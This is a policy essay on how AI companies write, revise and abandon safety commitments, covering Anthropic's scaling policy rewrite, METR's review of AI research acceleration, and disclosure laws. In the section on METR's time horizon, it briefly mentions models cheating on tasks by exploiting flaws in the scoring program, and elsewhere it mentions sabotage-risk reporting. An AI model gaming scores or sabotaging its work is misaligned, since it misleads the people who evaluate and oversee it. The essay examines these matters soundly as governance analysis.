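Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. In TheZvi's summary, Karnofsky argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and end up regretting some. TheZvi replies that everyone who would rather not be bound says this. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky also described how much work the existing ASL-3 protections had taken and said that the highest security level on RAND's scale was not currently achievable. A promise to reach that level before going further could have meant an indefinite halt. TheZvi takes him to mean that Anthropic should not slow down just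 because it cannot prevent theft of its model weights, even if its models were dramatically speeding up AI research.

The other argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. The public might then get a misleading picture of the danger.

This claim is believable, partly because it is unflattering to the company that makes it, and an episode from the same month fits it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage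 its work, although the threshold did not yet require one. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic was deciding a close question in which one answer would have been much worse for the company, though nothing shows that it judged Opus 4.6 dishonestly.

Anthropic didn't necessarily have to withdraw the promise to solve the incentive problem, however. The problem arises because the company that faces the consequences of crossing a threshold also decides whether it has crossed one. Anthropic solved it by removing most of the consequences, but it could instead have given the decision to someone else.

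### What people thought they had been promised

Many of the critics had seen the policy as a Ulysses contract, a commitment meant to bind one's future self. TheZvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. According to Habryka, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their systems from state-backed hackers.

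In one earlier exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is consistent with what he wrote, but it means that a reader could know exactly where the lines were without any assurance that they would stay there. The policy had always said that Anthropic could revise it, but according to Habryka, people who raised this possibility were often dismissed.

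People who remembered an older assurance were more disappointed. Ruben Bloom said that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

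Few of these critics thought Anthropic should pause just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people who break promises should be held to account. TheZvi thanked the company for admitting the change before it mattered, but still considered it a broken promise that would make later agreements between companies or with governments harder to reach. So the dispute is mostly about what consequences Anthropic should face for breaking its word. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the company had misjudged how willing governments and rivals would be to cooperate, and that the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of them.

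### Is an honest revision better?

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and came to think better of it. They reason that Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which in the company's view would have cost it the ability to do safety research at the frontier;
- keep the promise and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding;
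- drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

They prefer the last because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it won't follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the public had lost less than it seemed. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other frontier developer gives such structured explanations of its decisions to go ahead.

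Their verdict is still mixed. The promise to pause meant that releasing a dangerous model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause might have alarmed governments into acting. They doubt that admitting to high risk in a report would have the same effect. They worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its roadmap goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. They add that if the real problem is that stopping alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

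By February 2026 there was a strong case for Anthropic to be honest, because a company that has decided not to keep a promise should tell people before they rely on it any further. But this is the time consistency problem again, because Anthropic had already benefited from the promise for more than two years. It had won over recruits and quieted critics, some of whom accepted its continued scaling on the understanding that it would stop if the danger grew. The public benefited too. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. So the promise did some good even though it was never kept, but it is hard to see how a company could make the same bargain twice.

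### A pause without a promise

Anthropic has since held back models without a general promise requiring it to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by TheZvi, reprints Amodei's reply to a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, one of which was about the abandoned commitment to pause. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting. According to TheZvi, he defended the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

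On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay, soon after METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the next generation of models called for a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The 2023 promise was written for almost exactly this situation. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not punish the company for waiting, at least over one day of trading.

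TheZvi had written in the spring that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about it. Six weeks may or may not be long enough to count, but the delay weakens the claim that a leading developer can't realistically stop for its own reasons. In the same essay, though, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The company was also free not to delay, so outsiders have only its record and its leaders' judgement, not a rule, for predicting what it will do next time.

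### How the promise lapsed

Anthropic mainly dropped the promise by rewriting it. Two other routes played a smaller part:

- Non-performance: Hubinger had once pointed to a commitment to set the conditions for the level after ASL-3 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. The company dropped a duty of this kind in March 2025 because it added "unnecessary complexity", and according to Williams and Freund it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.
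- Exception: Anthropic made it much easier to invoke an exception in 2024, but withdrew the promise before it needed to invoke one.

Anthropic moved the threshold for automated research by openly changing the text, not by quietly reinterpreting it. A change of ownership played no part, since Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until nine months later.

Anthropic could do all of this alone. Its rule for amendments does not require the agreement of any regulator, customer, employee or outside reviewer.

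Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it came into force, which was the minimum notice the policy allows. The competitor clause of 2024 or the company's growing trouble with its research threshold might have led an attentive reader to expect the change, but anyone who wanted to argue for keeping the promise had to do so after it was withdrawn. Readers also got less detail about this change than about several minor revisions, for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every altered word. The changelog has only two sentences on version 3.0, which call the new policy a comprehensive rewrite and link to an explanation.

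## Writing the trigger and defining its terms

Anthropic had to rewrite its promise to pause before it could openly abandon it. A company with a vague promise can abandon it without rewriting it, because nobody can show that the promise ever applied. The wording of the trigger, the condition that obliges the company to act, therefore matters a lot.

### The parts of a testable commitment

Suppose the operator of a reservoir makes this promise to the town downstream: "If the county's hydrologist reads more than 40 metres on the gauge at our dam, our duty engineer will open the spillway within two hours, unless people are in the channel. If the gauge fails, she will open it anyway." The promise has eight parts, and the operator could use a gap in any of them to avoid opening the spillway.

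| Part | In the operator's promise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The duty engineer | Everyone can assume it was someone else's job |
| Trigger | Water above 40 metres | "High water" means whatever the operator likes |
| Measure | The gauge at the dam | The operator can pick a gauge that reads 38 |
| Who measures | The county's hydrologist | The operator reads its own gauge |
| Deadline | Two hours | The engineer can open the spillway next week |
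| Required act | Opening the spillway | A phone call might count as a response |
| Exception | People in the channel | The operator makes up exceptions during the flood |
| Default | Open it if the gauge fails | A broken gauge suspends the promise |

Writers can easily forget to specify what happens when the measure fails, and this default also affects how well people maintain the measure. If a broken gauge meant the spillway stayed shut, an operator who disliked opening it would have little reason to repair the gauge.

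The if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment primer have most of these parts. In its worked example, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even store the model. "Substantial" and "highly unlikely" still need numbers or tests to define them.

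The primer also quotes early company frameworks, which differed most in what they required the company to do. Under its framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level too early, it would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. Google DeepMind could therefore keep this promise without pausing, by writing a better test. It also decided case by case which safeguards a dangerous capability needed.

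### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to step aside for a value-aligned project close to building AGI and to assist it. The promise makes clear who must act and uses the word "commit", but nearly everything else is unspecified.

OpenAI wrote that a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the ...". But "typical" and "might" leave it free to use another condition, and nobody can measure the probability directly. Suppose the promise depends on the average estimate of four OpenAI executives, who put a rival's chance at 20, 40, 55 and 70 per cent. The average is about 46 per cent, so the promise does not apply. If the executive who said 20 resigns, the average rises to 55 per cent and OpenAI must stop competing, although nothing about the rival has changed.

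The other terms are harder still. OpenAI gave no test for whether a project is value-aligned and named no judge, so it would decide for itself. It would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy, just when that conclusion would hurt it most. OpenAI also didn't fully specify what it would then have to do. It said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, which the rival would have to accept, and it set no date by which it would stop competing if the talks went on too long.

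A company that cannot define a term can still say who will apply it and when. OpenAI's vagueness was defensible in 2018, when nobody knew what a race to AGI would look like and a rigid definition might have obliged it to help the wrong project. But OpenAI could have asked an outside panel to vote every January on whether any project met the description, and promised to start no new large training run while the panel's answer was yes.

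### Three ways to make safeguards depend on a rival

Anthropic added a competitor clause to its policy in 2024, and other developers have written their own. These clauses mention the rival's behaviour in different parts of the promise, which affects what outsiders can see.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, included an exception that let the company lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

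Google DeepMind attached the condition to its framework more broadly. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The condition could therefore matter simply because other developers haven't adopted similar protocols, even if no rival has done anything reckless.

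Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. In its framework of the same month, it said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model would not meet that definition if a rival's public model already made the scenario possible.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide novices through making a nerve agent, and each of the three companies is about to release a similar one. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards and explain why. Google DeepMind could point out that its protocols were always conditional. Meta could conclude that its trigger had not been met, and then it would not need to invoke an exception or announce a change.

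OpenAI's wording is the best of the three because it requires the company to leave evidence. But it still lets OpenAI decide whether the conditions hold, and it ties the company's minimum standard to its least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards rate ten on some scale and the rival's rate three, OpenAI could lower its own to four. A tighter clause would also set a date on which the old safeguards return unless an outsider confirms that the rival is still behind.

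### Two pledges at the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments. The third, about model weights, is close to what Larkfield's founders want to promise. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, which an auditor could check from the access records. They agreed to detect insider threats in a way "consistent with" how they protect their most valuable trade secrets. A company that protects its trade secrets badly could keep this promise by protecting its weights equally badly. They also promised to store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" but didn't name a standard.

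The pledges cover only models more powerful than "the current most advanced model" the company has produced. If "current" means September 2023, they cover every stronger model built since. If it means today, a new model might stop being covered once it exists, because it is then the company's most advanced model and cannot be more powerful than itself. The companies probably did not intend the second reading, but the wording allows it.

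In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of 16 companies had kept these promises. The pledges contained no clear tests, so the team broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words. They then searched the documents each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

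The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13 per cent. The average for securing model weights was 17 per cent. Three indicators covered this pledge, so the companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points. Only five of the 16 companies earned any points: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

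The low score shows that, a year or more after most companies had signed, outsiders usually could not tell whether they had kept the promise. It doesn't show that the other eleven left their weights unprotected. The researchers counted only public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish details of their security. Some of the companies also largely don't develop models.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Governments should tailor commitments to what each company does, since a company without models has no model weights to guard. Companies should also report what they have done, for example six months after signing.

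The next White House pledge followed little of this advice. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with four points. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that these include controls to monitor what models can do, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

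A useful standard comes from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can require companies to sign agreements that reduce them. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article whose author's team at CFIUS negotiated such agreements, applies this standard to the accord.

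The accord's main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and then lists the four layers of controls and audits. According to the article, any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because they make the sentence impossible to prove false. A signatory that never hires an auditor can still sincerely believe that it should. The sentence therefore fails the test of verification, and since the accord obliges nobody to act, there is nothing to monitor or enforce. The accord might still be effective if it persuaded companies to adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped, but the article argues that it leaves their commercial incentives unchanged.

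The signatories use "will" only at the end, when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An outsider could check whether they met, but "regularly" sets no interval, and they could meet without producing a standard. A version that could pass the test might read: "By 31 March 2027, each company will appoint an outside auditor and publish the auditor's name. On 1 April, the White House will publish a list of the companies that have not." This would not ensure that the audits were good, but the public would know on 1 April which companies had broken the first promise.

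### A number with three values

A numerical trigger may be clearer than words like "appropriate". METR, an outside evaluator, publishes a measure that might serve as one, called a model's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A developer could promise not to let a model work unsupervised on the company's own systems once the model's time horizon passes 40 hours.

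In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it.

So whether the model met the 40-hour trigger depends on how cheating is scored. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill. A developer that wanted to keep going could choose the 11.3-hour figure and defend that choice in good faith.

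The promise could have prevented this by including the scoring rule, but only if its writers had foreseen the cheating. A default also covers problems that nobody foresaw. The developer could promise to treat the limit as passed if reasonable methods give results on both sides of it. This will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but without it the developer gets more freedom whenever its tests get worse.

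### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a much more careful definition holds up. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think is close. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would "at baseline". For this second route:

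- Anthropic must observe the doubling or expect it.
- The pace must be compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up even more.

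Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because reported productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress had not sped up nearly that much.

The definition still left Anthropic to judge a close case. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate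 was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered an overall acceleration above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

A month later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report published with the model, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of 26 October, Anthropic had still not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

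#### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic had invited METR to examine the question from inside the company. METR's staff studied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staff surveys. They also held around 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the result. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing information. The evaluators submitted about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

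METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup.

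#### Do the two measures match?

METR's measure of "about twice as fast" differs slightly from Anthropic's threshold. METR compared the current pace with the average over one past period, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress it made without significant help from AI. If that progress was 20 per cent faster than METR's average, a speedup of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.6. METR also measured well-specified tasks, which a computer can often mark, while Anthropic's definition concerns progress in capabilities more broadly.

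In close cases, small differences in wording decide whether a policy applies. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. A policy that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet apply. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so 80 per cent would be enough.

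The evaluators also interpreted the evidence differently from one another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion paper, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, judging from the later report, thought the threshold had been crossed.

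#### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, answered the same day. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

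Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling.

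Letting the trigger include expectations was a good choice, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish.

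The required action is weaker than the trigger. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. But in the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Outsiders learned that the threshold had been met, but they had no fixed date by which anything had to change.

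Anthropic has since adopted a rule that defines the restricted act much more clearly. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the rule bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Someone with the company's logs could check compliance in an afternoon, once they knew what "advances the frontier" meant and which work counted as safety research.

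### Larkfield's promise, rewritten

Larkfield's founders can now replace "We intend to secure our models before scaling" with something testable. They choose a size limit of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a one followed by 27 zeros. For the security standard they choose Level 4 of the five in RAND's 2024 guidelines, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. They also hire Tidewell, a fictional security firm, as the assessor:

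> Larkfield will not start a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations until Tidewell has confirmed in writing that every system that will hold the model's weights meets RAND's Security Level 4. On the day the run starts, the confirmation must be no more than 90 days old, and Larkfield must have published it at least 14 days earlier. If Tidewell has not given this confirmation, for any reason, Larkfield will not start the run. This rule applies regardless of what competitors do.

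The commitment defines "Larkfield" to include any company it controls and anyone it pays to train a model. The size of a run includes all the operations used to train the model, plus those used to train any earlier model whose weights it starts from. If a run planned to stay under the limit passes it, Larkfield will stop the run within 24 hours and wait for the confirmation.

| What happens | Under the old sentence | Under the new clause |
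|---|---|---|
| Larkfield trains a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, then trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁶ | Nothing | The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷, so the further training needs confirmation |
| Tidewell finds that one of nine systems reaches only Level 3 | Larkfield calls its models "secure" | No run |
| Tidewell resigns halfway through its assessment | Nothing, since the sentence mentions no assessor | No run |
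| A rival starts a run ten times as large | Larkfield "intended" to wait | No run |

The clause depends on the size of a training run, which is an imperfect sign of danger. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it is becoming a worse one, since models there improved faster without faster growth in computing power. A very capable model might need only 9 × 10²⁶ operations, and Larkfield could train it on badly protected computers without breaking its commitment. The founders accept this weakness because they can estimate a run's size before it begins, but can test a model's abilities only once there is something worth stealing.

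The strict default also gives Tidewell a lot of power, because it can halt Larkfield's largest runs by doing nothing. The founders could require Tidewell to answer within 60 days and publish its reasons, but if it misses the deadline, the run must still wait, because otherwise Larkfield would gain from a slow assessor. The clause is now hard to misread, but it is still on a web page that the chief executive can edit.

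## Rules for changing a commitment, and public records of changes

If Larkfield's chief executive can delete the new clause on the morning of a large training run, abandoning it brings the company only some embarrassment. However well worded, a promise protects people only for as long as it takes to change it, and in most of the industry that change can be immediate. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes safety frameworks as written and enforced by the developers themselves, and notes that Google DeepMind's own safety council reviews whether the company has followed its framework.

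### Six limits on the power to amend

Anthropic's edit of May 2025 is a useful case for comparing the limits a company could put on itself. On 14 May, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who had, or could ask for, access to the systems that process model weights. On 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time.

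There is a reasonable case for the edit, since some employees need that access to do their jobs and it is very hard to stop all of them from misusing it. But Anthropic weakened the requirement eight days before having to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the old one.

| Limit | How it works | Effect in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company publishes a draft before approving it | With 30 days' notice, critics could have objected from mid-April |
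| Waiting period | The old text stays in force for a fixed time after approval | With six months' wait, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard or be late |
| Published reasons | The company explains the change | The edit goes ahead, with an explanation |
| Outsider's consent | Someone outside management must agree | The edit depends on who that person is and what they know |
| Freeze | The company cannot weaken a rule once its trigger is near | No edit until the model has met the old standard |
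| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless the company renews it | No effect, unless the date happened to fall that month |

A waiting period before a rule change takes effect works only if it is longer than the warning managers get that the rule will be a problem. Otherwise, they can start the change as soon as they see the problem and be free of the rule in time. For example, if a company sees the problem when it orders chips 200 days before a training run, it can change the rule in time with a 90-day waiting period, but not with a 365-day one.

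With a freeze, nobody has to guess how far ahead managers can see, but the rule must define "near". If the company tests its own models, it also decides how near they are to a trigger. A developer at the frontier may always be near some trigger, so a freeze on every change might prevent it from fixing a mistake for years.

It therefore makes sense to slow down only the changes that weaken a promise, and to let a company strengthen one immediately. But some changes do both. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause and added Risk Reports, and people still disagree about whether the exchange was good. A cautious rule would treat a mixed change as a weakening.

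The US Food and Drug Administration has a method for separating routine changes to medical devices from serious ones. Its Predetermined Change Control Plan, which Rost (2026) mentions in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is for devices that evolve after they go on sale. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but anything outside the plan needs a new review. An AI developer could likewise list in advance the changes it considers routine, such as moving to a newer edition of a security standard, and use a slower procedure for the rest. Unlike a developer's voluntary commitments, however, the agency's rules are backed by its power to withdraw a device from the market. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments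 the weakest by design.

### How three changes came to light

Limits on changing a commitment help only if someone notices when a company ignores them. In three well-known cases, the time between a change and its discovery ranged from a few hours to more than fifteen months.

| Change | Date of change | Date of discovery | Who drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | 4 February 2025 | The same day | Journalists, including those at Bloomberg and the Washington Post |
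| Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | 14 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
| xAI gives up its status as a public benefit corporation | By 9 May 2024 | 25 August 2025 | CNBC, from state records in Nevada |

Google changed a page that many reporters knew and published an essay about its new principles the same day. The essay presented the new text but did not mention what had been removed, which journalists pointed out.

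Anthropic listed its edit in a public change log, but Greenblatt complained that the company had quietly weakened a requirement just before it would apply. Readers had to compare two long documents to see how much the new exception covered, and few people do that in the week of a product launch.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had presented itself as a public benefit corporation when it started. Anyone could have looked up its status in Nevada, but for over a year nobody who did so told the public. This was the most important legal change of the three and took the longest to find, because it was in a company register and not on a web page that people read.

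The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' published policies through its Watchtower project. In the basic technique, a program downloads a page at regular intervals and compares it with the previous copy, and a person then decides which differences matter. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many pages, so a company can't easily deny what it used to promise.

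Such tools miss promises that a company breaks without changing the text. Ayobami gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 without a model card (the document describing a model's abilities and limits), although it had promised to report such information publicly.

### What belongs in a change log

A company can make the watchdogs' work much easier by keeping its own log. Larkfield's first entry could record the replacement of its original sentence:

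| Item | An uninformative log | A useful log |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | "Policy updated" | "We intend to secure our models before scaling" |
| New text | A link to the current policy | The whole clause on runs above 10²⁷ operations |
| Date | "This quarter" | Approved on 4 January, in force on 18 January |
| Approver | "Larkfield" | The board, by five votes to one |
| Reason | "Improved clarity" | The old sentence named no size of run and no security standard, so nobody could check it |

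The approver's name shows who thought the change was justified, and the vote count shows whether anyone objected. A written reason is useful later. If Larkfield says it lowered its standard because a piece of equipment was unavailable, readers can ask for the old standard back once the equipment is on sale.

The log should also include rulings on what a term means, because a page tracker can't detect a ruling that nobody writes down. Someone outside the company should hold a copy, since the company can edit the log just as it can edit its policy.

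### California's SB 53

California now requires some of this by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to have a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later training that builds on it. The duty to have a framework applies only to companies that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

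The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it decides when to update the framework. The law doesn't prescribe any particular threshold or safeguard, so a company could comply fully even if its framework said it used no outside assessors.

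A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators did not define "material" or require advance notice, an outsider's approval or a copy of the old text. The rule seems to allow a developer to remove a test from its framework on 1 June, release a model without that test on 2 June, and publish the new framework and its justification on 30 June.

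When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. This makes the trick harder to hide, because readers who knew the old framework might notice on 2 June that a test was missing.

The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. So a company that sincerely announces a policy and later changes its mind has probably not broken this rule, but one that keeps advertising a safeguard it has dropped may have.

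Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. For the smallest company that needs a framework, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens cannot. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law, and the employer may not punish them for it. These employees may be the only people who can compare the framework with what happens inside the company.

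It is less clear which documents the law covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate document. A developer could put modest promises in such a document and ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, then argue that the 30-day rule covers only the modest ones. But the Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a voluntary safety policy could also fit that definition. No court has settled the question. The ban on misleading statements applies wherever the company makes them.

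### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach to published frameworks and adds higher fines for repeat offenders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires a more detailed change log than either state does, but less of the log is made public.

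| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a changed framework | The public, within 30 days | The public | The EU's AI Office in full, within five business days; the public gets a summary where one is needed to limit risk |
| Explanation | A published justification | A published justification | A log with the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed |
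| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

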